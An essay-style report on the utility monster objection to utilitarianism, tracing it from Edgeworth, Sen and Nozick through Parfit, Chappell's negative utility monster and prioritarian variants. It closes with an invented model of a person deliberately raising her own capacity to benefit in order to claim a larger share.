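# Utility monsters and the deliberate enlargement of one's own capacity for welfare

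## Welfare, sums of welfare and the capacity to benefit

A utility monster is an imaginary being that gains so much more welfare from resources than anyone else that maximizing total welfare would mean giving it nearly everything. The American philosopher Robert Nozick named it in 1974, in an objection to utilitarianism, the family of views on which we ought to promote overall welfare. Nozick's monster already has this capacity, but a being might also be able to acquire it. A person might drug, rebuild, speed up or copy their own mind until it gained more from each unit of resources than other minds do, and then ask for a larger share. This report uses "self-enlargement" to mean deliberately increasing one's own capacity to benefit, the number of persons one counts as, or one's moral status. Whether self-enlargement justifies a larger share depends on the moral theory, and also on some distinctions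 that are easy to blur.

### What welfare is

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Being good for something is different from simply being good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is good but not good for the painting. We can assess a person's welfare at a moment or across a whole life. It can also be negative, as for someone in unending agony whose life is worse for them than no life at all.

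Philosophers usually sort accounts of welfare into three groups. Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, measured pleasures by their intensity and duration. By this measure, a barely sentient oyster that lived long enough would have a better life than a fulfilled human being. Some hedonists accept this awkward result.

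Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well when they get what they want. They can explain why many people would refuse a machine that gave them delightful illusions until they died, since most of us want to do things, not just seem to do them. But their theory has trouble with new desires that a person could acquire. The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but leaves its user with a powerful craving every morning, which a free and endless supply then satisfies. If welfare is the sum of satisfied desires, becoming addicted makes the user better off.

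On the third account, the objective list theory, things such as knowledge and friendship are good for a person whether or not that person wants them. Critics find this elitist, and some defenders reply that an elitist theory can still be true.

These accounts differ on what self-enlargement would consist of. For a hedonist, the enlarged mind feels more pleasure, or feels it for longer. For a desire theorist, it has more desires or stronger ones, and these need to be easy to satisfy. On an objective list account, it would have to turn an hour or a dollar into more knowledge or deeper friendship than other minds can, and changing its feelings alone would not achieve that.

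### Adding welfare up

Total utilitarianism is the view that we ought to bring about the greatest sum of welfare. Average utilitarianism replaces the sum with the average per person. Both are aggregate theories, which rank outcomes by combining the welfare of individuals into one measure. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, compares a world of 100 people at welfare level 10 with a world of 200 people at level 5. Each contains 1,000 units of welfare, so a total utilitarian thinks them equally good, while an average utilitarian prefers the smaller, happier one. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had already noticed this difference. He wrote in *Methods of Ethics* that population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is greatest, which may be well past the point where the average peaks.

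For a fixed population, the total and average views always rank outcomes the same way, because dividing every sum by the same number leaves their order unchanged. A utility monster that already exists is therefore equally a problem for both. Their rankings can differ only when the number of beings changes, through birth or, in stranger cases, copying. Even then, the average view does not obviously avoid the problem, because it ranks a world with one ecstatic inhabitant above a world of ten billion people who are each slightly less ecstatic.

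Adding up welfare across people assumes that we can compare one person's welfare with another's. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, an article on the textbook's website, reports that most economists since the 1930s have followed Lionel Robbins in thinking that every mind is inscrutable to others. Edgeworth, in *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), had proposed the smallest increment of pleasure that a person can notice as a common unit, equal for everyone. On that measure, a mind that can distinguish many more levels of pleasure than ours can also have far more pleasure. Rejecting all such comparisons removes the problem of utility monsters, but it also leaves no sum of welfare to maximise.

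### Diminishing marginal welfare

Marginal welfare is the extra welfare that one more unit of resources produces. For most goods, it falls as a person's holdings rise. Venkatesh (2025), in *Utilitarianism Is a Form of Egalitarianism*, asks what $500 would do for three people. Jeff Bezos would probably not notice it, a professor might fly business class to her next conference, and a Bangladeshi factory worker could put another child through school or fix a leaking roof. Studies within countries fit this pattern, finding that health and self-reported well-being rise with income, but by less and less. Neither measure is welfare itself, so Venkatesh treats the studies as suggestive.

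This is why utilitarians normally favour fairly equal shares of resources, even though they do not value equality for its own sake. Suppose two people would get the same welfare from the same amount of money, but one has more than the other. The next dollar does more good if it goes to the poorer person, and this remains true until they have equal amounts, so equal shares give the greatest total welfare.

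The argument needs both of its premises, that returns diminish and that the people are alike. The first is an empirical generalisation, which the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed in the eighteenth century. Karelis (2008) argues against it in *Distributive Justice and the Public Good*. Harry Frankfurt pointed to thresholds, where one extra dollar makes something affordable and so does more good than the dollars before it. Edgeworth saw that if returns rose over some range, even people of equal capacity might have to receive unequal amounts. The utility monster objection challenges only the second premise.

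Welfare does not have diminishing returns as money does, and intuitions about the monster can go wrong by overlooking this. Parfit, in *Equality or Priority?*, stipulates that a person who rises from 99 to 100 benefits as much as one who rises from 9 to 10. The units measure benefits, so they cannot be equal amounts of money. MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell (2023), in *The Equality Objection*, compare a world of 1,000 people at welfare level 45 with a world of 500 at level 80 and 500 at level 20. The unequal world has the larger sum, 50,000 against 45,000, yet many people recoil from it. It looks much less shocking when the welfare levels are converted into money at a standard rate of diminishing returns. The choice is then between $13,500 for everyone and a split of $50,000 for half and $10,000 for the other half. The conversion does not settle which world is better, but it gives a reason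 to check whether a reaction to welfare figures is really a reaction to imagined amounts of goods.

### Two people and ten units

Suppose we have ten units of a resource to divide between two people, Ann and Ben. In the first case, returns are constant and each person gains one point of welfare per unit. Every split then yields ten points, so a total utilitarian has no reason to prefer one split to another. Sidgwick would break the tie in favour of equality, the only pattern of distribution he thought needed no special justification.

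If Ben now gains two points per unit and Ann receives *a* units, the sum is *a* + 2(10 − *a*), or 20 − *a*. This is greatest when *a* is zero, so Ben gets everything. The result would be the same if Ben gained only one per cent more per unit than Ann, because with constant returns each unit does more good for Ben than for Ann, however many he already has.

Diminishing returns change this. Suppose Ann's first unit brings her 10 points, her second 9, and so on down to 1 for the tenth. Ben gains twice as much at each step, from 20 points for his first unit down to 2 for his tenth. If *k* is a person's capacity to benefit, Ann has *k* = 1 and Ben has *k* = 2. Edgeworth distributed the resource in small increments, giving each to whoever would gain most from it. The first five units go to Ben. His sixth unit and Ann's first are worth 10 points each, so each of them gets one. Ann then gets her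 second unit, worth 9 points. Ben's seventh unit and Ann's third, worth 8 points each, use up the stock.

Ben ends with seven units and Ann with three, for a sum of 125 points. An even split would have produced 120, and giving Ben everything would have produced 110. If the two had been alike, with *k* = 1 for both, the best split would have been five each.

How far the shares shift depends on how quickly returns fall and on the size of *k*. If welfare rose with the square root of resources, Ben would get eight units instead of seven. On the original schedule, Ben's tenth unit is worth *k* points and Ann's first is worth 10, so once *k* exceeds 10 a total utilitarian gives Ben everything despite diminishing returns, which makes him a small-scale utility monster. Ninety-five years before Nozick, Edgeworth had stated the general rule that "the more capable of pleasure shall have more means",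 and he meant it as a result, not an objection. He allowed an exception if having nothing at all is infinitely painful. In that case, the best division approaches equality as the stock shrinks towards famine, even between people of unequal capacity.

### Level, gain, ceiling and status

People who discuss utility monsters tend to conflate four facts about a being: how well off it is, how much welfare it gains from the next unit of resources, the highest level of welfare it can reach, and how much its interests count.

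Ann and Ben show that a person's level of welfare is distinct from how much they would gain from another unit. At the best split Ben has 98 points and Ann has 27, yet an eleventh unit would bring Ann 7 points and Ben only 6, so it should go to her. Here the worse-off person would gain more, but the worse-off person can easily be the one who would gain less. Parfit discusses Thomas Nagel's case of a parent with two children, one healthy and one with a painful handicap. Moving to the city would leave the healthy child at 20 and the handicapped child at 10, and moving to the suburbs would leave them at 25 and 9. The handicapped child is far worse off and also stands to gain less. Utilitarians look only at the gains, so they choose the suburbs, where the total is 34 rather than 30.

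A being can be capable of very high welfare without gaining much from extra resources. Edgeworth defined a greater capacity for happiness as getting more pleasure from the same means and also more additional pleasure from the same additional means. He admitted that these might not go together. People devoted to the higher pleasures might get more from a bare minimum than sensual people could get from any fortune, while the sensual gained more from each addition. In that case, he thought, the first advantage would mainly affect who should populate the world, and the second who should get the resources. A blissful being that needs almost nothing may therefore be the best kind of being to create, but it is not a utility monster, because it has no great claim on anyone's resources once it exists.

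Moral status is how much a being's interests count, as distinct from how strong those interests are. A being of higher status would have a stronger claim than Ann to relief from exactly the same pain. Utilitarians do not rank beings in this way. In *Everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one*, Guidi traces their slogan from Bentham to the economist Arthur Pigou. The slogan gives every person the same status, and Sidgwick extended the concern to all beings that can feel pleasure and pain. Ben receives seven units even though he counts for exactly as much as Ann, because giving equal weight to equal interests does not guarantee equal shares.

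Claims about capacity can nonetheless be used to justify privilege, as claims about rank are. Edgeworth supposed that capacity for pleasure rises with evolution, and concluded that the sum of happiness justified privileges of birth, of talent and "of the male sex". A claim of this sort can at least be tested against evidence, and Venkatesh holds that the evidence on income and welfare undermines it. Ben's *k* can be stipulated in an example, but the capacity of a real class of people has to be established, and those people have an interest in the answer.

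### Rules other than the greatest sum

Prioritarianism is the view that, in Parfit's words, "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." Prioritarians still add up benefits, but they give extra weight to benefits for people at lower levels of welfare. How much extra weight to give is a matter of judgement. Nagel's parent would choose the city only if the handicapped child's one point counted for more than the healthy child's five.

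Maximin is the rule that we should make the worst-off person as well off as possible, however much worse off this makes others. Chappell and Meissner (2023) object in *The Separateness of Persons Objection* that this rule, taken literally, would require us to give a lollipop to the most miserable person on Earth rather than prevent a nuclear war that would somehow leave that person unharmed.

The table applies these rules to Ann and Ben, still using the diminishing schedule and whole units. The prioritarian row assumes that the moral value of a person's welfare rises with its square root. A stronger priority for the worse off would move the split further towards Ann.

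| Units for Ann and Ben | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare | Sum | Who favours this split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | 0 | 110 | 110 | none of these views |
| 3 and 7 | 27 | 98 | 125 | total and average utilitarians |
| 4 and 6 | 34 | 90 | 124 | prioritarians, with square-root weighting |
| 5 and 5 | 40 | 80 | 120 | those who want equal resources |
| 7 and 3 | 49 | 54 | 103 | followers of maximin |

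Maximin gives most of the stock to Ann, because Ben's greater capacity to benefit means he needs fewer units than she does to reach any given level of welfare. If Ben could choose his own *k* before the division, he would have reason to raise it under the first rule and to hide it under maximin.

Rights, by contrast, limit what anyone may do to a person for the sake of the sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* illustrates Nozick's version with the example that nobody may kill one innocent person even to stop someone else from killing three. On the same view of property rights, if five of the ten units already belong to Ann, nobody may take two of them from her to raise the sum from 120 to 125. Ben can ask her for them or offer something in exchange, but his capacity to benefit gives him no claim to them.

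## Nozick's utility monster and its counterpart in agony

### Forerunners in economics

Edgeworth applied his rule, that those more capable of pleasure should have more, to votes and reproduction as well as goods. He thought that a greater capacity for happiness might justify giving a person extra votes, as John Stuart Mill had thought wisdom might. In the simplest version of his theory of population, people above a certain capacity have as many children as they can and people below it have none, although he doubted that anyone should act on this without the highest scientific certainty. An earlier writer had objected that people differ in capacity only because their education differs. Edgeworth answered that hardly anyone could still believe this, given what was known about heredity.

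His society still does not give everything to its most capable members, because he believed that no surplus of refined pleasure at the top could make up for severe physical want at the bottom. This is a claim about human psychology that a being with strong enough pleasures would falsify, and nothing else in the theory protects other people from such a being.

The case for redistribution also rested on psychology. Arthur Pigou argued in *The Economics of Welfare* that rich people lose fairly little when they all become poorer together, since much of their satisfaction comes from their relative position. He conceded that things would be different if rich and poor were "two races with different mental constitutions" and the rich were naturally better at getting satisfaction.

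In 1973 the economist Amartya Sen presented the same arithmetic as a fault in utilitarianism. *Equality of What?* (Sen 1979) restates the case, in which a disabled person gets half as much welfare from any given income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. A utilitarian who divides a fixed sum between them gives the wizard more. If Ann is the disabled person and Ben is the wizard, she gets three of the ten units and he gets seven, as before. Ann is worse off both because she gets less welfare from any given amount and because she receives a smaller amount.

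Sen grants that disabled people do not always gain less from extra income. If the next thousand pounds would buy a wheelchair, a disabled person may gain far more than anyone else, and a utilitarian will then favour them. Sen's objection concerns people who have less welfare at an equal division and also gain less from another unit of income. It requires only that being worse off should carry some weight of its own, which utilitarians deny, and not that the worse-off person's claim should always win.

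He also rejects rescaling the welfare figures to make Ann's gains look larger, because the figures would then reflect how much we think her gains matter rather than how much better her life goes. Sen calls the equality that utilitarians favour among people of equal capacity "egalitarianism by serendipity".

### Nozick's passage

Nozick's monster takes everything from everybody, whereas Sen's wizard takes a larger share from one person. Nozick introduces the monster while discussing how we should treat animals, in *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He asks there whether rights, which he treats as moral side constraints on what we may do to others, protect only people.

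Nozick thinks animals count for something. He holds that it would be wrong to snap your fingers to music if doing so would somehow kill 10,000 contented cows. He then asks about a person who enjoys swinging a baseball bat where a cow's head is in the way. The person takes no pleasure in the cow's death and could exercise another way, but would enjoy that less. Anyone who condemns this but eats meat for the extra pleasure of the taste needs to explain how the two cases differ.

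Nozick considers the position "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, we may sacrifice an animal whenever people or other animals gain more than it loses, but we may never sacrifice a person for the benefit of others. He compares this position with utilitarianism, which seems to require that we all be sacrificed to a utility monster if it gets "enormously greater gains in utility from any sacrifice of others than these others lose". Similarly, if people always gained more from killing an animal than the animal lost, the mixed position would require or allow us to sacrifice animals almost every time. Nozick thinks this would make animals too subordinate to people, and concludes that even for animals, utilitarianism is not a complete moral theory.

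Nozick describes the monster in two sentences, which later writers have treated as a standalone argument against utilitarianism. We can set out that argument as follows.

1. If utilitarianism is true, we ought to do whatever produces the greatest sum of welfare.
2. There could be a being that gains more from every sacrifice than the victims lose, however much it already has.
3. If that being existed, sacrificing everyone else to it would produce the greatest sum of welfare.
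4. Sacrificing everyone else to it would be wrong.
5. So utilitarianism is false.

The argument does not require the being to exist. Utilitarians usually offer their principle as true in every possible case, so one possible case in which it goes wrong would be enough to refute it.

### The part of the objection that is new

In *Negative Utility Monsters* (2021), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell tries to separate the different things that make the case disturbing. He notes that some readers object to any morality that demands such large sacrifices, however deserving the recipient. Others object that feeding people to the monster violates those people's rights. Neither objection has much to do with monsters, since both would apply equally if we had to give up our lives for a very large number of ordinary patients.

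The remaining objection is that one individual's interests should not outweigh those of everyone else in the world combined. Chappell considers this the distinctive one, and most replies to Nozick are best judged by how they deal with it.

### Whether anyone can imagine such a life

In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Derek Parfit replies that we cannot imagine the utility monster well enough for our reaction to it to be evidence about the principle. For the monster to produce the greatest sum of happiness from all of mankind's resources, its life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as other people's, and we have no idea what that would be like.

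*A Bestiary of Utility Monsters* (Barta 2021) quotes a fuller version from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. In it, a life a million times better than that of the luckiest person you know would have to be as far above that person's life as that person's life is above a barely conscious oyster's. Parfit called the monster a "deep impossibility" in that book, but he allowed that it might still be a partial test of moral principles.

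Stroppa, in *The Monstrous Conclusion*, finds this unconvincing. It is unclear which law of nature would stop a being from having any given amount of welfare. More importantly, someone may be unable to grasp how good the monster's life is and still be confident that no amount of goodness in one life would justify the loss of everyone else's. Such a life might not even need strange pleasures, since an extremely long and otherwise mundane life could reach the required total if each further pleasant year adds as much welfare as the last.

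The monster is also easier to imagine if it has to outweigh fewer people, and the objection does not require it to outweigh the whole human race. On an island of ten people, one might gain twenty times as much welfare from each ration as any of the others. We have some idea of what it is to enjoy something twenty times as much as someone else does, or at least a better idea than we have of a millionfold difference. If returns are constant, a total utilitarian would give that person all the food not needed to keep the other nine alive. This is less shocking than Nozick's version, but many people will still think it wrong. Parfit's reply therefore weakens the most dramatic form of the objection but does not answer smaller-scale versions like this one.

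### A limit on the welfare of one life

One could also deny that such a being is possible by claiming that a single life can contain only a limited amount of welfare. Suppose that no life can be worth more than 1,000 points and that an ordinary good life is worth 50. A monster that starts from zero can then gain at most 1,000 points, so its gains can never justify the loss of more than twenty ordinary lives. It might still have first claim on every resource, but only until it reached the limit.

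The limit has to be fairly low to be useful. Eight billion lives at 50 points each contain 400 billion points, so a ceiling of a trillion would protect nobody. Limited resources do not rule out monsters either. Barta considers the argument that a being with endless wants would need infinite goods, which cannot exist, so nobody can have a duty to supply them. He then notes that we can redefine the monster as a being that should get all the goods there are.

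Stroppa thinks nobody has yet established a ceiling on welfare. Stroppa reports that economists who assume one have done so mainly to avoid paradoxes about gambles with unlimited expected payoffs, and that those paradoxes have other solutions. Philosophers disagree about whether lengthening a happy life can keep improving it without limit.

Chappell has an argument that bears on whether a person's welfare has an upper limit, though it doesn't prove that there is one. Suppose you could have either fifty more good years for certain or a gamble with equal chances of a hundred more good years and instant death. Both options offer fifty years on average, but Chappell thinks it would be irrational to give up the certain fifty. If so, a hundred extra years are worth less than twice as much as fifty. His explanation is that much of a life's value comes from core projects that a person can complete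 in a normal lifespan, after which further years are a minor bonus. This shows that returns to longer life diminish, but the total value could still grow without limit, as the square root of a growing number does.

### One huge life and one huge population

Parfit also thought that the serious problem for people who add up welfare is an enormous population of people whose lives are barely worth living, which he labelled Z and called "another Utility Monster". Ten billion people at welfare level 100 have a total welfare of one trillion. A single life worth two trillion has a larger total, and so do two trillion lives worth one point each. In the second case, the extra welfare comes from the number of lives rather than the quality of any of them, and Parfit thought that we can imagine that perfectly well. He called the claim that some such population would be better than ten billion excellent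 lives the Repugnant Conclusion.

Stroppa doubts that the two cases differ as much as Parfit believed. Some philosophers have said that we cannot imagine trillions of people any better than we can imagine a monster's bliss. Stroppa therefore formulates a separate conclusion about the single huge life, the Monstrous Conclusion: for any population, however large and happy, there is a better one that contains just one individual.

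Nobody has to die in this case, because the happy billions never exist, and there is no inequality, because the monster is alone. Yet the conclusion that the monster's world is better still seems absurd to Stroppa, and probably to most people. If so, harm and inequality cannot fully explain what is wrong with monsters. Total and average utilitarians both have to accept the conclusion, since a lone monster can have higher total and average welfare than any given population. So do people who combine the two views, and people who think only lives above some decent minimum make the world better.

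### Accepting the verdict, or setting limits to it

A utilitarian can also accept that we should feed such a monster if it existed. One reader of the 2018 blog version of *Negative Utility Monsters* commented that utilitarians should say that of course we would give it all the cake, once we had confirmed that it enjoys cake billions of times more than we do. That condition would be hard to meet, because any being that stood to receive everything would have a strong reason to exaggerate its pleasures.

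Utilitarians can explain at least part of our reluctance to sacrifice everybody to a utility monster. In any real situation, a calculation that favors the sacrifice is far more likely to be mistaken than correct, and acting on a mistake of that scale would be terrible. But this explains only what we should do when we are unsure. Nozick stipulates that we are sure the monster would gain more than everybody else would lose, and the sacrifice still looks wrong.

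Nozick's own answer was that people have rights. Essential Scholars (2022), in an introduction to his thought, bases these rights on the fact that we are distinct individuals who can direct our own lives, and adds that a group may not do to a person what none of its members may do. A reviewer of *Anarchy, State and Utopia* in the magazine Reason approves of Nozick's claim that nobody may be sacrificed for others because each of us has a separate life to lead, but complains that he says little about what such rights rest on.

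Rights explain well why we may not push people into the monster's mouth. They are less help in explaining why we shouldn't give it all the food that belongs to nobody, since that takes nothing from anyone. Nozick was also unsure how firm the constraints on harming people are. He suggests that we may feel a constraint is not absolute when breaking it would save people from excruciating suffering. He suggests it may also relax somewhat to prevent animal suffering, as when causing one person slight discomfort would spare 10,000 animals from agony. Anyone who allows such exceptions has to explain why a very great benefit to a monster could never justify one.

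### Whether humans are already monsters

Nozick suggested that people might be "utility devourers" with respect to animals, and *Humans are utility monsters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that they are. It starts with one monster and a million lesser beings, then scales the case up to nine billion monsters and nine million billion others, which is roughly our relation to ants. When a government plans a hydroelectric dam, nobody adds up the losses of all the squirrels in the valley. The post argues that the same people who find the monster repugnant would also find it repugnant to let humanity die out to save any number of nematode worms, and would give as their reason that humans are much more intelligent and emotionally complex.

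The comparison between humans and Nozick's monster shows less than it seems to. The monster receives everything because someone has added up the welfare on both sides and found that it gains more. The post's complaint about the dam is that nobody counts the squirrels' welfare, so their interests are ignored rather than outweighed. Nozick did count animals' interests, and he decided that the extra pleasure Americans get from eating meat does not justify the harm to animals. If he was right, humans gain less than farm animals lose, and so are not utility monsters towards them.

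People can also justify putting humans first without claiming that humans feel more than animals do. A reader of *Num Nums* (2021), Chappell's blog post announcing his paper, remarked that common sense comes close to treating *Homo sapiens* as a utility monster, but that many people would base our special rights on the ability to deliberate, make long-term plans and hold ethical views. That is a claim about moral status.

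The comparison does pose a problem for anyone who defends our use of animals by appealing to our greater capacity for welfare, as Edgeworth did. History Ireland's *From ethics to economics* illustrates his position with a chicken whose happiness counts for something, but for less than the welfare a human gets from eating it. Someone who reasons this way has no obvious ground for complaint if a being arrives whose capacity exceeds ours as ours exceeds the chicken's, whether it was born with that capacity, was built with it or acquired it on purpose.

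### The Negative Utility Monster

Chappell's own version keeps the monster's huge gains but changes its starting point. He wants a being that we can imagine benefiting more than everyone else combined. Given what he says about fifty and a hundred years, making its happy life longer is not enough. He instead imagines a being that suffers immensely at every moment of a life as long as you like. Resources can relieve its suffering.

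This monster cannot be killed, which matters because, as readers of the blog version saw, a quick death would otherwise raise its welfare to zero and let everyone else keep their cake.

The case depends on there being no limit to how bad a life can be, and Chappell cites Parfit on this point. Parfit (1984) compares two hells. In one, ten innocent people suffer great agony for fifty years. In the other, ten million people suffer just as badly for fifty years minus a day. To deny that the far greater sum of suffering makes the second hell worse, we would have to say that additional agony hardly matters beyond some point, which Parfit finds very implausible. He says an extra person in agony is always just as bad, however many others are already suffering.

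This argument is about numbers of people, but Chappell needs a claim about one life. The argument extends to one life only if the monster's thousandth year of torture is about as bad for it as the first. That seems reasonable, because agony has no obvious counterpart to the core projects that make the early decades of a happy life so valuable, and thus no similar reason for later years to matter less. Parfit also reports that most of us would prefer the same quantity of suffering to be spread thinly over many lives, which suggests that concentrating it in one life makes things worse, if anything.

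However, limiting how much happiness can count, but not how much suffering can, has an odd consequence. Suppose a wonderful life goes on forever, with one day of agony in every century. If happiness can add only so much to the life's value and each day of agony counts in full, the life will eventually become worse than nothing, although every century in it is splendid. Parfit found a similar problem for whole populations, which he called the Ridiculous Conclusion, and tried to avoid it by treating suffering differently when the life that contains it is worth living. The negative monster's life is not worth living, so a similar fix would not weaken Chappell's case.

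#### Resources that belong to nobody

Chappell first asks how we should allocate a large pile of unowned resources. Each item could spare either a human a week of mild suffering or the monster a year of torture. A utilitarian would give the monster the whole pile, and Chappell thinks this is very plausibly correct. This allocation violates no rights and requires no one to sacrifice anything they already have.

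If he is right, one individual's interests may sometimes outweigh everyone else's. This is the strongest part of the paper. A critic can still make the narrower objection that one individual's *happiness* should not outweigh everyone else's interests, but would then have to explain why happiness and relief from agony should be treated differently.

#### Resources that people already have

Chappell then removes the restriction to unowned resources. To set aside what we might do for our descendants, he supposes that there will be no future generations whatever happens. Humanity can either enjoy its last few years or end itself early to relieve the monster's remaining suffering. Utilitarianism implies that we should all sacrifice ourselves.

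Chappell admits that this is much less obvious, but he thinks it is defensible and nothing for a utilitarian to be embarrassed about. He suspects his critics of status quo bias, and asks why the monster should suffer for centuries just because we happen to have what it needs.

That is a fair question about money or land, which people often hold by luck, but it is less persuasive about our lives. People don't draw their lives by luck from a common stock, and someone who refuses to die for a stranger is not usually guilty of status quo bias. So a defender of rights can accept everything Chappell says about the unowned pile and still reject the mass sacrifice. Chappell could leave this disagreement open, because he is arguing against the idea that one individual may not outweigh many, which is a separate issue from rights.

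#### One at −220 and nine at −200

An anonymous referee suggested a case that still raises the question of how many individuals benefit, but in which the monster's position is less extreme. The monster has a welfare level of −220, and nine other individuals are at −200 each. There are ten resources, each of which can relieve the monster of two points of suffering or any other individual of one.

If each individual gets one resource, the monster rises to −218 and the other nine each rise to −199. The sum improves by 11 points, from −2,020 to −2,009. If the monster gets all ten, it rises by 20 points to −200, which puts everyone at the same level and brings the sum to −2,000. Utilitarians, prioritarians, followers of maximin and people who want equal welfare should therefore all give everything to the monster. The only argument for the even division is that it benefits ten individuals instead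 of one.

Some people still prefer it. Chappell replies that identical treatment is fair when people have identical interests, but that it is unfair to treat people with greater needs as if their needs were the same as everyone else's. The case is useful because it isolates a wish to spread benefits widely, which none of the usual theories of distribution captures. That wish may partly explain our reaction to Nozick's monster. It does not seem strong enough to explain the whole reaction, since the wish seems much weaker here, where the recipient is the worst off of the ten, than in the original story.

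### Why Nozick's case seems so damning

If one individual can rightly outweigh all others, Chappell needs to explain why so many people recoil from Nozick's version. He offers two explanations.

One possible explanation for our resistance to the utility monster is that we fail to imagine the case as Nozick describes it. We picture a creature that gets somewhat happier with every victim but soon approaches some natural limit. We correctly judge that feeding everyone to that creature would be a terrible mistake, even by utilitarian standards, but we wrongly assume that it is Nozick's monster.

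The other explanation is for readers who insist they can imagine the monster. Nozick's monster starts from a neutral or happy life, while the negative monster starts from torture. Prioritarians care about that difference, so they would expect us to respond differently to the two. On this account, the utility monster vividly draws out a familiar intuition, and utilitarians can respond to it as they already respond to prioritarianism. They might call the intuition a rule of thumb we learned because badly off people usually gain more from the same resources.

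We can partly separate these explanations by looking at monsters that are easy to picture. If our trouble were only a failure of imagination, we should be willing to give everything to a person whose extra gains are modest and clearly described, such as the islander who enjoys each ration twenty times as much. Most people would probably still hesitate, particularly if that person were already well off. The wish to favour the worse off, or some other idea of fairness, may well explain much of this hesitation. That would be less comfortable for utilitarians than Chappell suggests, because even if the objection is not new, utilitarianism is false if prioritarians are right.

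Prioritarianism can still favour giving the monster almost everything. Suppose we can divide ten units between Ann and Ben in any proportion, and each unit gives Ann one point of welfare and Ben *k* points, however many units they already have. If the moral value of a person's welfare equals its square root and Ann receives *a* units, the total moral value is √*a* + √(*k*(10 − *a*)). This is greatest when *a* = 10/(1 + *k*), so Ann's share shrinks towards zero as Ben's capacity grows. The table compares this with two stronger kinds of priority.

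| Moral value of welfare *w* | Ann's units if *k* = 1 | Ann's units if *k* = 9 | Ann's units if *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √*w* (mild priority) | 5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| log *w* (stronger) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| −1/*w* (stronger still) | 5 | 7.5 | 9.1 |

If we give only mild priority to the worse off, Ben is still a utility monster. If the priority is logarithmic, his capacity doesn't affect his share, and if it is stronger, a greater capacity reduces his share. An intuition in favour of the worse off therefore supports our reaction to Nozick's case only if the intuition is quite strong.

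Even logarithmic priority does not avoid Stroppa's Monstrous Conclusion, because the logarithm of one person's welfare can grow without limit and so exceed any finite total. Stroppa's solution, which he calls Asymptotic Prioritarianism, is to limit how much one person's welfare can matter morally without limiting the welfare itself. Suppose a life at a positive level *w* has a moral value of *w*/(*w* + 100). This value always rises with *w* but never reaches 1. Two lives at level 100 have a value of one half each, so together they outweigh the life of any utility monster.

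The drawback is that benefits to very well-off people count for almost nothing. On the same formula, a person at level 9,900 has a value of 0.99, and no further benefit, however large, can add as much as 0.01. Raising someone else from zero to two points adds nearly 0.02. A tiny benefit to a badly off person can therefore outweigh an unlimited benefit to a very well-off one. Stroppa accepts a principle of this kind as a theoretical drawback, arguing that other versions of prioritarianism already face a milder form of it.

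### The priority monster

Giving extra weight to the worse off creates a different kind of monster. Theron Pummer's unpublished manuscript *The Priority Monster*, which Chappell cites, describes someone so much worse off than the rest of us that, given this extra weight, the slightest relief for them would justify imposing great harms on everyone else. In the comments on *Num Nums*, the philosopher Philip Swenson describes a similar creature that he uses in his teaching. It is more miserable than any of us, and making it slightly less miserable would take almost all of our resources.

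Pummer's monster and Chappell's both suffer terribly, but Chappell's gains a great deal from every resource, while Pummer's may gain almost nothing. Utilitarians therefore help Chappell's monster and leave Pummer's with very little. Prioritarians may have to give everything to the monster in either case.

How bad this is for prioritarians depends on the weights they use. *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off* distinguishes leximin from other prioritarian views, which use finite weights. Leximin applies maximin and considers the second worst off only to break ties, so the priority monster is an immediate counterexample to it. With finite weights, large enough benefits to better-off people can outweigh benefits to the worst off.

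Finite weights can still become very large. Suppose the weight of a point of welfare doubles with every ten points down the scale. A point of relief for someone at −200 then counts about a million times as much as a point for someone at zero, since the weight has doubled twenty times. One point of relief for the monster would justify taking a point from each of nearly a million people.

Prioritarians can prevent this by limiting the weight itself. If no benefit ever counts for more than ten times as much as the same benefit to a person at zero, a point of relief for the monster can never justify taking a point each from more than ten such people. But then the extra priority has to level off, so a person at −300 may have hardly any more claim to a given amount of relief than a person at −200. Prioritarians who accept this will choose between very miserable people much as utilitarians do.

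## A person who raises their own capacity to benefit

Nozick's and Chappell's monsters have their capacities from the start, so neither example addresses how people would behave if they knew that a greater capacity to benefit brought more resources. Barta describes a change that someone could choose, an implant that empties the stomach as it fills so that fullness never cuts short the pleasure of eating. Barta uses the example to illustrate constant returns and doesn't ask why anyone would get the implant, but one reason would be to receive more food if a total utilitarian were distributing it.

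### A hundred people and a hundred units

In a model invented for this report, 100 people share 100 units of a resource, and each person's welfare is *k* times the square root of their share. Everyone starts with *k* = 1, so each person gets one unit and has one point of welfare, for a total of 100.

A total utilitarian maximizes the sum of welfare by moving resources until a little more would do the same good for anyone who received it. Someone with a share of *x* gains welfare at a rate of *k*/(2√*x*), and these rates are equal when √*x* is proportional to *k*. Shares are therefore proportional to *k*².

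Now Cleo, one of the hundred, raises her *k* from 1 to 3. The stock is split into 108 equal parts, of which she gets nine and each of the others gets one. Her share rises from 1 unit to 8.33, and everyone else's falls to 0.93. Her welfare is three times the square root of 8.33, or 8.66. Each of the others drops from 1 point to about 0.96. Most of them might hardly notice, but together the 99 lose 3.74 points. The total rises from 100 to 103.92.

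The table shows what happens if she goes further.

| Cleo's *k* | Her units | Her gain | The others' loss | Rise in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.33 | 7.66 | 3.74 | 3.92 |
| 10 | 50.25 | 69.89 | 28.82 | 41.07 |
| 100 | 99.02 | 994.09 | 89.15 | 904.94 |

### Why enlargement pays too well

At *k* = 3, Cleo gains 7.66 points, but the total rises by only 3.92 because other people lose 3.74 points when 7.33 units of their resources go to her. Those units account for 5.66 points of her gain. The other two points come from her original unit, which gives her three times as much welfare when *k* triples.

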